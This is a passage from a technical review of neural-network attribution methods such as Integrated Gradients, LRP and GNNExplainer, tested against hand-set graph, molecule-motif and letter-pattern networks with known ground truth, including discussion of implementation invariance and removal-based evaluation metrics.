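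Nerini and colleagues call a set of edges important if removing the whole set overturns the prediction but removing only part of it does not. In the example, removing one red neighbour's edge leaves a majority of two to one, but removing any two produces a tie. Every pair of red edges is therefore an important set, and the ground truth is their union, which contains all three red edges. The definition handles redundancy well. For the OR alarm, it would mark both detectors as important, because both must be switched off to silence the alarm.

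The blue edge counts as unimportant because removing it only makes red more certain. But because the edge still affects the output, IG would give it a negative score as large as the positive score of a red edge. The formal requirement ignores signs, so this score would count as an error. IG's near-perfect results suggest that the tests kept the signs.

Nerini and colleagues ran their tests on random graphs of 1,000 nodes and three networks of scientific papers linked by citations, with 100 nodes to explain in each. Besides IG and LRP, they tried Deconvolution, another method that passes scores backwards through the layers, and GNNExplainer, which searches for a mask that hides as much of the graph as possible while preserving the prediction. They rated how well the scores separated important from unimportant edges with a measure that has a maximum of 1 and falls sharply when a few unimportant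 edges rank near the top. All four methods averaged above 0.9 on the two sparser citation networks. On the densest, LRP scored 0.975, GNNExplainer 0.953, IG 0.921 and Deconvolution 0.657.

One recurring error involved chains of two edges. Suppose node C passes its label to node B, which passes its own majority label to the target node A. If A is red and B is blue, the edge from B to A is unimportant. The edge from C to B is also unimportant, because C can influence A only through B. Yet the methods often gave the edge from C to B a high score. Nerini and colleagues corrected this by lowering the score of any edge that leads into an unimportant one, which raised Deconvolution from 0.657 to 0.962 and IG from 0.921 to 0.969. GNNExplainer gained little because it tended to mark every edge in the chain as important, so the correction rarely applied.

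The other fault appeared in dense graphs, where LRP and Deconvolution gave nearly all edges scores close to zero. Nerini and colleagues traced this to the size of the weights, and the formula suggests why. In the densest random graph, a node has about 50 neighbours. If one colour leads by 20, the output is σ(20), where the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying all the weights by a quarter changes no classifications but turns σ(20) into σ(5), where the slope is about 0.007. With smaller weights, Deconvolution came close to IG.

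### Atoms, bonds and messages

A message-passing network for molecules stores a list of numbers for each atom. At each layer, the network adds up the messages from the atoms bonded to that atom and computes a new list from the total. One layer carries information across one bond, so detecting a large motif takes several layers.

Matuszek and colleagues built 14 such networks for WOMBAT, each detecting one motif. They took the motifs from a published list of 4,860 substructures found especially often in biologically active compounds. The list is written in SMARTS, a notation for chemical search patterns in which a wildcard can stand for any atom. They picked motifs of different sizes by hand and did not try to represent all of chemistry, so, for instance, none of the 14 motifs contains an alcohol or a nitrile. The largest network has seven layers.

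Hydrogen atoms are not nodes in these networks. Every other atom enters as two one-hot vectors, one with 100 positions for the element and one with 10 for the number of hydrogens attached. A bond is a one-hot vector with four positions, for single, double, triple and aromatic. The message from atom i to atom j is

mᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢ · W_from) × ReLU(xⱼ · W_to) × ReLU(eᵢⱼ · W_bond),

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the atoms and eᵢⱼ describes the bond. The multiplication works as a logical AND, because the message is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit. Atom j then adds up its messages, together with a constant b called the bias:

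zⱼ = ReLU(b + Σᵢ mᵢⱼ).

If a layer computes several features, each has its own weights and its own bias.

The network for Pattern 12 is small enough to follow in full. It detects an aldehyde group, in which a carbon with exactly one hydrogen has a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. One layer computes two features for every atom:

- A is on if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and has a double bond to an oxygen.
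- B is on if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and has a single bond to any atom.

In propanal (CH₃–CH₂–CH=O), for example, the receiver term has to detect a carbon with exactly one hydrogen. A weight of 1 for carbon and −1 for every hydrogen count other than one would do this. The CH carbon then gives 1, the CH₂ carbon gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the oxygen gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

So only the CH carbon can receive messages, and it has two neighbours. The oxygen's message is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for A and 0 for B, because the bond is double. The CH₂ carbon's message is 0 for A, because the sender is not an oxygen, and 1 for B. This gives the following values.

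| Atom | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CH₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step, the readout, checks whether at least one atom has all its features on. Let pᵢ be the product of atom i's features. Matuszek and colleagues built every network with two alternative readouts:

r₁ = max(p₁, p₂, …)

r₂ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − p₁) × ReLU(1 − p₂) × …).

Both r₁ and r₂ give 1 for propanal and 0 for acetone, whose central carbon has a double bond to an oxygen but no hydrogen. They can differ for larger motifs, because r₁ can grow without limit while r₂ never exceeds 1.

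Pattern 12 requires only one suitable neighbour, but most of the motifs require a count, which the network handles with the bias. To test whether a nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours, each carbon sends a message of 1 and the bias is set to −3. Four carbons give ReLU(4 − 3) = 1, and three give ReLU(3 − 3) = 0.

### Absent atoms and relevant atoms

Setting all of an atom's entries to zero has the same effect on these networks as deleting the atom. Its sender term is then zero in every message it sends, and its receiver term is zero in every message it could receive. Its new value is ReLU(b), which is also zero because the bias b is not positive in any of the 14 networks. The all-zero baseline therefore represents an absent molecule. In the colour counter, by contrast, black pixels disturbed the counts, and in the bracket network a blank symbol acted like a closing bracket.

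Deleting an atom leaves a gap that would not occur in nature. Removing the CH₃ group from propanal, for example, leaves the neighbouring carbon one bond short, because it is still recorded as having two hydrogens. The network's output remains well defined, even though its input is no longer a molecule.

In the ground truth, the relevant atoms are those in any copy of the motif, including atoms that match a wildcard, because the motif is incomplete without them. In propanal, the oxygen, the CH carbon and the CH₂ carbon are relevant, although almost any other atom could replace the CH₂ carbon. Only the CH₃ carbon is irrelevant. A molecule without the motif has no relevant atoms.

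Matuszek and colleagues had to relax some of the SMARTS patterns, because a message-passing network can count an atom's neighbours but cannot determine which particular atoms they are. Pattern 6, for example, consists of two neighbouring CH carbons, each with two further neighbours. The original SMARTS pattern requires these four neighbours to be different atoms. If the two carbons are in a three-membered ring, they share the third ring atom as a neighbour, so there are only three further neighbours. The original pattern does not match this structure, but the network accepts it because each carbon has the right number of neighbours.

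The original and relaxed versions of Pattern 6 differed on 591 of 10,000 molecules, either in whether they found the motif or in which atoms they matched. For Pattern 2 they differed on 184 of 248, but for all the patterns together they differed on under 1%. The attribution test is still fair, because the ground truth follows the relaxed version that the network computes, but a few of the motifs are no longer quite the ones in the published list.

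For a similar reason, none of the motifs contains a ring. Cyclopropane is a ring of three CH₂ groups and cyclohexane is a ring of six. Every atom in both rings is a CH₂ carbon with two CH₂ neighbours, so all the atoms send and receive the same messages, however many layers the network has, and neither readout can distinguish the two rings. About two thirds of the patterns on the published list contain rings, including all the aromatic ones, so the restriction excludes a large part of medicinal chemistry. The molecules in the tests may still contain rings outside the motif.

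### Checking the networks

Hand-set weights can contain mistakes, so Matuszek and colleagues tested the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public database. For each motif, they collected up to 5 million molecules of each of three kinds: molecules that contain the motif, random molecules that don't, and molecules that lack it but share at least half of its local structural features. The last group is the hardest test because a network that checked only part of the motif would often misclassify them.

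No network made an error with either readout. Each correctly rejected more than 5 million molecules, which is strong evidence against false alarms. The evidence that the networks never miss a motif is weaker for rare motifs, because only 24 molecules contained Pattern 3 and 34 contained Pattern 5. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally proved the networks correct, but the weights follow explicit rules that a reader can check layer by layer.

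### How seven methods ranked the atoms

Matuszek and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on up to 10,000 molecules with each motif and 10,000 without it. Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX were so slow that the researchers ran them on at most 100 molecules with each motif. They scored each method's ranking of the atoms by the chance that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen atom outside the motif, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a method that gives every atom the same attribution scores 0.5. They left out molecules made up entirely of the motif, which have no other atoms to compare.

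The table shows the averages over all 14 motifs.

| Method | How it works on a molecule | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Sums gradients as all atoms and bonds grow from zero | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | Averages each feature's effect over random orders | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | Searches for one connected group of important atoms | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Saliency | Takes the gradient at the real molecule | 0.972 | 0.500 |
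| Gradient × input | Multiplies that gradient by the input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| PGExplainer | Trains a small network to score bonds | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | Searches for a mask for each molecule | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Saliency and gradient × input do well with r₁ but give every atom a score of zero with r₂. When a molecule contains one copy of the motif, r₂ reduces to 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the same function as the one-input network whose gradient vanished at x = 2. For Pattern 12, p is exactly 1, where this function has a corner, so the zero scores are partly due to the software convention that ReLU's slope at zero is zero. For larger motifs, p can exceed 1, where the function is flat in both directions.

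With r₁, the gradients do not vanish, but they reach only one copy of the motif because the maximum depends on a single atom. This matters most for motifs that often occur several times in a molecule, such as pattern 10, a CH carbon with any three neighbours. On this pattern, IG averaged 0.870 with r₁ and 1.000 with r₂. With r₂, two copies of the motif contribute symmetrically along IG's path, so both receive credit.

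An average close to 1 can hide frequent small errors, so Matuszek and colleagues also counted the molecules that a method ranked perfectly, with every motif atom above every other atom. With r₂, IG ranked every tested molecule perfectly for 11 of the 14 motifs. The next table gives the counts for the first five motifs, which include the three exceptions.

| Motif | Perfect rankings by IG | Perfect rankings by Shapley value sampling |
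|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 7,621 of 7,660 | 85 of 100 |
| Pattern 2 | 236 of 236 | 57 of 94 |
| Pattern 3 | 22 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Pattern 4 | 964 of 1,137 | 60 of 100 |
| Pattern 5 | 29 of 31 | 20 of 31 |

Shapley value sampling did worst on Pattern 3, the largest motif, where it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules. The method switched on each molecule's atoms in 100 random orders. When a molecule has one copy of a motif, the output stays at 0 until the last necessary atom is switched on, and that atom gets all the credit for that order. In a large motif, some atoms may never come last in 100 orders and so score zero, the same as atoms outside the motif. Matuszek and colleagues found that using more orders improved the rankings, so the shortfall comes largely from the approximation rather than the Shapley value itself.

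SubgraphX returns a single connected group of atoms, so if two copies of a motif lie at opposite ends of a molecule, it must either leave one out or include irrelevant atoms between them.

### A methyl group that matters for 2% of the path

IG erred most often on Pattern 4, misranking atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules. This motif is an ester connected by two CH₂ groups to a nitrogen, which also carries two ethyl groups (CH₂–CH₃). Matuszek and colleagues traced the error in one molecule whose nitrogen has a fourth neighbour, a methyl group (CH₃) that isn't part of the motif. IG scored this methyl carbon higher than the end carbons of the two ethyl groups, which do belong to the motif.

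The network has to treat a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours as a special case. Its test for at least three carbons gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 when there are three, but ReLU(4 − 2) = 2 when there are four. The next layer checks that the nitrogen has at least two ethyl groups. Since messages multiply, a value of 2 would make one ethyl group count as two. Matuszek and colleagues therefore added a unit, C, which tests for at least four carbons. When C is on, it blocks the route for nitrogens with three carbons and opens a separate route for those with four.

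Along IG's path, every non-zero entry for the atoms and bonds has the same value α, which rises from 0 to 1. A carbon's message to the nitrogen is the product of a sender term, a receiver term and a bond term, each equal to α. Four carbons therefore give

C = ReLU(4α³ − 3).

This unit stays at zero until α³ reaches ¾, at α ≈ 0.91. Beyond that point, raising the methyl carbon's entry by a small ε changes its message from α³ to α²(α + ε), so C rises by α²ε. The methyl carbon now has a nonzero gradient, as do the three carbons in the motif.

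The increase reaches the output only if the later units are on as well. The unit that looks for two ethyl groups receives C × α⁴ from each of them, where α³ comes from the ethyl group and another α from the bond. With a bias of −1, its value is

ReLU(2α⁴(4α³ − 3) − 1),

which becomes positive at α ≈ 0.964. If the remaining weights are all 1, the network's rules imply that the output then climbs from 0 to 1 by about α = 0.98 and stays there. This agrees well with the gradient that Matuszek and colleagues observed, which appeared at about 0.96 and peaked at about 0.98.

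Almost the entire rise in the output happens in this stretch, which covers less than 2% of the path, so the motif atoms' scores also build up there. The methyl carbon has more influence than either ethyl end carbon because it strengthens C, which multiplies the contributions of both ethyl groups, while an end carbon strengthens the contribution of only one. By the formulas above, the methyl carbon's gradient is about two and a half to three times as large as an end carbon's throughout the stretch, so a finer numerical integration would not correct the ranking.

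Deleting the methyl group has no effect on the output, because the network then uses its three-carbon route instead of its four-carbon one. But if the methyl carbon is at half strength and everything else is at full strength, the output falls to 0, because C is ½, which is enough to block the three-carbon route but too little to complete the four-carbon one. IG's score for the methyl carbon therefore reflects a real influence, but only on inputs with fractional atoms, which no molecule can produce. The score is wrong by the ground truth, which depends on whole atoms.

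The two errors on Pattern 5 have a similar cause. In one, a carbon in a ring outside the motif scored higher than some motif atoms. This carbon helps switch on a unit in the neighbouring CH₂ group, and that unit adds to the sum in a test for "at least one" such group. Another CH₂ group already passes the test, so the extra contribution does not change the result for the complete molecule. Near the threshold on IG's path, however, it raises the sum and gives the carbon a positive gradient.

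### Searches that never get started

GNNExplainer gave every atom the same score on 13 of the 14 motifs. To test whether poor settings caused this, Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 random combinations of settings on one molecule containing Pattern 14, a small motif in which a CH₂ carbon is bonded to a chlorine and one other atom. None of the combinations produced a correct attribution.

They don't identify the cause, but the counting units may be responsible. GNNExplainer usually starts with mask values near one half, which weaken every message. If a message of 1 shrinks to ½, a test for at least two neighbours gives ReLU(2 × ½ − 1) = 0. The network's output and its gradient are then both zero, so the search has no information about which mask values to raise. GNNExplainer works only on Pattern 12, which seems to be the only motif that needs no counting.

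Another experiment fits this explanation. Matuszek and colleagues wondered whether the networks' thresholds were too sharp, so they replaced each product with the smallest of its factors. A mask of ½ would still reduce a message to at most ½, so the test for two neighbours would still give zero. GNNExplainer failed on Pattern 14 again, this time with more than 11,000 combinations of settings.

### What PGExplainer can distinguish

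PGExplainer also succeeded only on Pattern 12, partly because of its design. It trains one small network on many molecules to predict a score for each bond from the final values of the bond's two atoms. Matuszek and colleagues then gave each atom the sum of its bonds' scores.

In the hand-set networks, most atoms end with all their values at zero, including many that belong to the motif. For Pattern 4, the rules leave only one atom active in each copy of the motif, the CH₂ carbon next to the ester's oxygen. The bonds in the ethyl groups connect two atoms with zero values, as do most bonds elsewhere in the molecule. PGExplainer receives identical inputs for all these bonds, so it must give them identical scores no matter how well it trains.

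PGExplainer doesn't have this problem with propanal. Both bonds in the aldehyde group involve the active CH carbon, while the bond between the CH₃ and CH₂ carbons connects two inactive atoms, so PGExplainer can separate the motif from the rest of the molecule.

The same should be true of Pattern 14, which also has three atoms, but PGExplainer failed on it under the standard settings. After a search for better settings, it succeeded in one of seven training runs, so unstable training must explain some of its failures. If its masks also weaken the messages at the start, PGExplainer may get the same zero gradients as GNNExplainer and overcome them only occasionally, by chance.

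Even on Pattern 12, PGExplainer learned a slightly wrong rule. The hand-set network requires both A, the double bond to an oxygen, and B, the single bond to another atom. A carbon forms four bonds, so one with a hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen nearly always has a single bond to something else. PGExplainer therefore learned to check only A.

The shortcut is visible with the formyl anion, HCO⁻, whose carbon has a hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen, and a negative charge in place of a fourth bond. A is on, B is off, and the hand-set network correctly finds no motif, but PGExplainer still marks the bond. In molecules that contain both an aldehyde group and a formyl anion, it marks both.

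Matuszek and colleagues also checked 140,000 molecules without the relevant motif, where no atom should have a score far from the others. PGExplainer failed on only one, which contained a formyl anion. The other methods given this test passed every time, though a method that gives every atom a score of zero passes automatically. If the classifier had been trained, PGExplainer's failure could have meant that the classifier looked only for the double bond. But the classifier's weights were set by hand to check both conditions, so the error must come from PGExplainer.

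## Networks that compute the same function with different weights

A person who sets weights by hand can usually build the same rule with several different sets of weights. They can then check whether an attribution method gives matching scores for the resulting networks, even when nobody agrees on what the scores should be.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same scores for two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They call such networks functionally equivalent, and they call this requirement implementation invariance. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention weights. Training can also reach either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on where it starts, and they see no reason for the scores to depend on that. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations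 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds that scores from methods without this property may carry information about the architecture.

### One function written two ways

The standard example is a pair of small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks f and g differ only in where they subtract the 1. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. If x₁ is below 1, the argument of the outer ReLU is negative in f and at most zero in g, so both outputs are 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every pair of real inputs.

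At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the IG path runs through the points (3α, α), where the output is ReLU(2α − 1). The gradient is 0 for both inputs over the first half of the path, and 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ over the second half. In both networks, IG therefore scores x₁ at 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ at 1 × −½ = −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues report that DeepLIFT and LRP give the two networks different scores.

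| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

DeepLIFT replaces each unit's gradient with its average rate of change between the baseline and the input. In f, the argument of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a rate of ½. Since x₁ changes by 3 and x₂ by 1, x₁ scores 1.5 and x₂ scores −0.5. In g, the argument of the outer ReLU rises only from 0 to 1, a rate of 1. The inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2, so x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores −1.

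Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule, which makes ordinary gradients independent of the intermediate steps, fails for average rates. (The inequality they print to show this is actually an equality, because its middle terms cancel. The problem arises only when there are several inputs to divide the change between.)

The LRP scores follow if the method ignores the constant −1 when it divides relevance among a unit's inputs. The version Hao used counts the constant as one of the contributions and gives 3 and −1 for both networks, the same as gradient × input.

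Hao's version of LRP still lacks implementation invariance. A copy of the network that counts a's and b's could read the string from right to left and still compute exactly the same function. In the original network, LRP assigned no relevance to the first two letters of abaa because the counter returns to zero after them. The copy's counter never returns to zero, so LRP would give the four letters 0.36, −0.36, 0.36 and 0.36.

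Guided backpropagation has a similar weakness. On f, it blocks the negative signal that arrives at ReLU(x₂), so it gives x₂ a score of 0 for every input, although raising x₂ can lower the output. Rewriting ReLU(x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(−x₂), which is equal for every x₂, gives the negative signal a direct route to the input and changes the score of x₂ at (3, 1) to −1.

Saliency, gradient × input and IG use only the gradients of the whole function. Occlusion, LIME and the exact Shapley value use only its outputs. So none of these methods can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input.

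### Two networks for the same letter patterns

Hao's two networks for finding ab, bc, cd or dc in a string give the same answer for every string, though one uses counters and the other uses an automaton. Hao expects every letter of aacb except the c to get a non-zero score.

The next table gives the scores for the output True, calculated from Hao's weights with exact integration for IG. The calculation assumes that the automaton has the fewest possible states.

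| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Saliency | 0, 0.49, 0.50, 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 1.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 |
| IG | 0.13, 0.13, 0, 0.27 | 0, 0.37, 0.15, 0.12 |
| LRP | 0, 0, 0, 0.54 | 0, 0, 0, 0.64 |

Only IG on the counter network clearly matches the expectation. As the letters' input values grow along IG's path, the gate that lets the b be counted opens at α ≈ 0.40, and the True score jumps from 0 to 0.27. The two a's control the gate, so they share the jump, and the b gets the rest of the increase.

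In the automaton network, the letters are too weak to cause the right transitions until α reaches about 0.67. The score then jumps to about 0.53, and IG divides the jump between the second a and the c. The first a gets no attribution because the second puts the automaton in the same state regardless of what came before. The c gets a share because the automaton rewrites its whole memory at each step, so the information that an a has occurred reaches the b only through the step that reads the c.

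Occlusion's scores differ because the two networks give the same output on every string of letters but not on every string with a blank. The counter network skips a blank, but the automaton network stores its starting state as all zeros, so a blank resets it to that state. With the c blanked, the counter network still detects the pattern ab, while the automaton network processes only the final b after the reset and outputs False.

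Saliency gives the c a score of 0.50 on the counter network because it also sums the gradient entries for absent letters, such as b. Mixing a little b into the third position would complete a pattern with the a's before it.

### Deleting letters until the pattern is gone

Hao also compared the methods with a deletion test on 100 random strings that contained a pattern. The test removed the letter with the highest score, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until no pattern was left. A good method should need few deletions. Deleting a letter, unlike cutting a hole in a picture, leaves a valid input, because any string of these letters is allowed.

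The table shows the average share of the string that each method removed. The best possible result was 42.7%, and random deletion removed 96.1%.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |

IG came close to the best possible result on the counter network but did little better than chance on the automaton network. LRP, gradient × input and saliency had identical results on the automaton network because they all score only the last letter. Using them means deleting letters from the end of the string until almost none are left.

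Occlusion probably did as well as 52.6% only because the program broke ties in favour of an earlier letter. On the automaton network, occlusion gives practically the same score to every letter it marks, and the last letter is always one of them. If the program had broken these ties in favour of the last letter, occlusion would also have deleted from the end and removed about 96%.

### A larger step size

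In another experiment, Hao varied only the counter network's constant u, from 0.6 to 64. This constant sets the size of a counter's step, v = tanh(u). The test string was accb. Hao describes all these networks as identical classifiers, but according to the published figures, the network with u = 0.6 gives accb a True score of 0.151, which does not exceed the score for False.

At u = 8, gradient × input produced only zeros because of saturation. IG still produced non-zero scores at u = 64. However, its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, although the step sizes of these networks differ by less than a millionth. Hao acknowledges that this doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the functions are not exactly equal, but concludes that the intuition behind it fails in practice.

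The weights suggest a different cause. Letters enter this network only through tanh(u · x), so increasing u makes each letter's contribution rise earlier on the path without changing the order of events. Exact IG therefore depends on u only through v. For all three networks, it attributes about 0.50 to the a, about 0.26 to the b and zero to each of the two c's.

The differences must come from numerical integration. At u = 64, the gate opens about 1% of the way along the path, over roughly 0.2% of its length. As with the colour counter, evenly spaced points can easily miss that stretch, and the a would then lose its score. A completeness check would reveal the error, because the scores should add up to 0.76. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and adding more points if it fails. They usually found 20 to 300 points enough, but used up to 1,000 for an LSTM that translates text.

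Hao's experiment is thus good evidence that the software can give different scores for nearly identical networks. It says little about IG as defined.

### Four ways to find an aldehyde

Matuszek and colleagues built three more networks for Pattern 12, the aldehyde group, and checked each on a million molecules. They designed one to help PGExplainer, one to hinder it and one to hinder IG. All the results below use the readout r₂.

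| Network | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One layer; two features of the CH carbon | IG ranks the atoms perfectly in 9,999 of 9,999 molecules |
| Pro-PGExplainer | Two layers; one final feature, on the CH carbon | PGExplainer ranks the atoms perfectly in every molecule |
| Anti-PGExplainer | Three layers; the final feature is on the CH carbon's neighbours | PGExplainer ranks the atoms perfectly in 5% of molecules |
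| Anti-IG | Six layers; most of them only pass features on | IG ranks the atoms perfectly in 7.6% of molecules |

PGExplainer's results follow from its reliance on the atoms' final values. On the original network, it learned to check only one of the two features. The pro-PGExplainer network combines the two into a single feature, so PGExplainer can no longer check one without the other.

The anti-PGExplainer network moves the final feature one bond outwards. In propanal (CH₃–CH₂–CH=O), this makes the CH₂ carbon and the oxygen the active atoms. Every bond, including the irrelevant one between the CH₃ and CH₂ carbons, then joins one active and one inactive atom. PGExplainer has to give all three bonds the same score, and the oxygen gets the same score as the CH₃ carbon.

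The anti-IG network uses three features in its first layer:

- A is on if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and has a single bond to any atom.
- B is on if the atom is an oxygen with any bond.
- C is on if the atom has any bond at all.

The next four layers pass these features on. An atom keeps a feature if at least one of its neighbours has C, which is true of every atom in a molecule of more than one atom. The last layer detects an atom with A that has a double bond to an atom with B. The four middle layers don't affect the answer for complete molecules.

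They do affect IG, because each middle layer multiplies the CH carbon's value of A by the sum of its neighbours' values of C. The neighbouring CH₂ carbon gets part of its C from the CH₃ carbon, so the CH₃ carbon can influence A even though it lies outside the motif. The output for the complete molecule doesn't show this influence. If all the weights are 1, the final product for propanal is about 8 × 10¹², and the readout cuts it to 1. Earlier on the path, while the product is still below 1, the CH₃ carbon does change the output.

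The table gives exact IG scores for the atoms of propanal, calculated from the network rules with all weights set to 1. The bonds receive the rest of the attribution.

| Atom | Original network | Anti-IG network |
|---|---|---|
| CH₃ | 0 | 0.06 |
| CH₂ | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| CH | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| O | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The ranking is still correct for propanal but wrong for butanal (CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–CH=O), which has one more carbon. For butanal, the same calculation gives the CH₂ carbon outside the motif 0.09 and the oxygen 0.07. Errors like this explain how IG could average 0.97 on Matuszek and colleagues' ranking measure and still rank so few molecules perfectly.

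### Equal on molecules, unequal in between

These results are consistent with the claim that IG is implementation invariant, because the claim covers only networks that are equal for all inputs, including inputs that no molecule could produce. The only information IG uses about a network is its gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. If two networks compute the same function on and around that path, their gradients there are equal, and so are their scores.

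The original and anti-IG networks give the same outputs for molecules, but their outputs can differ on the intermediate inputs along IG's path. With every atom and bond of propanal at nine tenths of full strength, the original network outputs 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and the anti-IG network outputs 1. IG gives the networks different scores because it evaluates them on these inputs.

Two networks that agree on every molecule can have different gradients even at a real molecule. One-hot inputs have no other valid inputs close by, so a function's values at valid inputs don't constrain its slope there. The same applies to letters and brackets, but much less to photographs, where a pixel can take many values between dark and bright.

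Methods that only delete whole atoms avoid the problem on this pair. In both networks, setting an atom's entries to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, and both then apply the same rule to what is left. Occluding whole atoms should therefore give the same scores for both networks.

### When a blank atom is an oxygen

Setting an atom to zero doesn't always remove it. Matuszek and colleagues built another network with a more common type of layer, GINEConv, in which an atom adds its own values to the messages it receives:

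x′ᵢ = MLP(xᵢ + Σⱼ ReLU(xⱼ + eⱼᵢ)),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of an atom and its neighbour, eⱼᵢ describes the bond, and MLP is a small fully connected network. The network looks for two things at once, a fluorine bonded to another atom and a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen. It made no errors on about a million molecules. Yet IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of the 9,999 molecules tested, and its average on the ranking measure was 0.708. Saliency did best, with an average of 0.788 and three perfect rankings.

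The weights account for much of this. The network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, which also represents a missing atom. Nothing about the oxygen changes when IG moves from the baseline to the molecule, so its score is zero. IG also fails to properly credit the atom bonded to the fluorine. That atom must be there to receive the fluorine's message, but the message has the same effect even if the atom's own entries are zero.

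In both cases, the ground truth describes the effect of deleting an atom, while IG measures the effect of blanking its features. These effects are the same in the 14 main networks, whose messages are zero unless both atoms are present, but they differ here. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that masking the connections between atoms might work better. The zero for oxygen was also a free choice. A network with a different vector for oxygen and an adjusted bias could make practically the same predictions, and IG would then credit the oxygen.

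Saliency did mark the oxygen, but Matuszek and colleagues regard this as an accident, because the method picked up gradients for other elements that the atom could have been.

This network detects a different rule from any of the 14, so the drop in IG's average from 0.999 to 0.708 combines the effects of the new layer and the new task. Nobody has yet built the same motif detector in both architectures.

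### The function or the computation

Whether these differences are faults depends on what an attribution should describe. On one view, it should describe only the function the network computes. Someone who asks which atoms led to a prediction wants to know about the molecule, so four layers that never change the output should not change the attribution. If they could, a developer could add such layers to obscure evidence that a network relies on a particular feature.

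This view requires a stated range of inputs. If the range includes every combination of real numbers, IG is invariant, and its different scores for the aldehyde networks are correct because the networks compute different functions. If the range includes only molecules and molecules with atoms deleted, the networks compute the same function, so the different scores are wrong. Matuszek and colleagues' ground truth uses whole atoms, so the narrower range applies, and IG's invariance guarantee does not hold there.

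On the other view, an attribution should also reflect how the network reaches its answer. Hao's counter network keeps a running record of the a's, while the automaton network must carry that information through every later letter. IG's score for the c in aacb reflects this difference, which could help an engineer because damage to the c would erase the automaton's memory but leave the counters intact.

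A method's scores can depend on a network's computation without describing it usefully. DeepLIFT's scores for f and g depend on where the network subtracts a 1, which few users would want to know. LRP's zeros for the first two letters of abaa don't describe the computation either, since both letters changed the counter. A score for each input also can't represent a gate, a counter or a state. Anyone who wants to know how the network works would learn more by examining those units directly.

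The narrower version of the first view therefore seems the better standard for scores that people take to describe real inputs. It favours methods that compare valid inputs, but such methods are not always available. A blank letter was not a valid input for either of Hao's networks, and the two networks treated it differently.

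## Testing the evaluation metrics themselves

Researchers usually rank attribution methods on trained networks by removing features and recording how the output changes. It is hard to tell from a trained network alone whether these scores favour faithful methods. With a hand-set network, they can score heatmaps both by removal and against the known rule, and check whether the two sets of scores agree.

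### Scores based on removal

Four removal scores are relevant here:

- **Deletion** removes features from the real input one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and plots the output at each step. The output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good.
- **Insertion** starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good.
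- **Sensitivity-N** removes N features chosen at random and compares the change in output with the sum of their attributions. After many random draws, it calculates the correlation between the two. Zhang and colleagues made 100 draws for each N, from one pixel to the whole picture, and averaged the correlations.
- **Fidelity** applies to an explanation that is a set of features, S. Fidelity⁺ is the fall in output when S is removed, and Fidelity⁻ is the fall when everything except S is removed. A good explanation has a high Fidelity⁺ and a low Fidelity⁻.

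*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as an advantage of Insertion and Deletion that they need no ground truth, but warns that both depend on the replacement value. Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with another colour. Matuszek and colleagues cite Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) for the usual objection that the altered input may be unlike any the network has been given. The output may then change because the input is unusual, even if the removed feature was irrelevant.

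In a trained network, nobody can separate these two causes. In the colour counter, both follow from the weights.

### One pixel removed twice

Zhang and colleagues call erratic output on unfamiliar inputs the unseen data effect, and they built it into the colour counter on purpose. The network's extra channels compute

R = ReLU(1 − ΣC)

for every pixel, where the sum runs over the colour detectors, including one for the grey background. If the pixel has a planned colour or is grey, one detector outputs 1 and R is 0. For any other colour, every detector outputs 0 and R is 1. The extra channels feed into the counting layers through random connections, so an unplanned colour may raise the orange count at one position and lower it at another.

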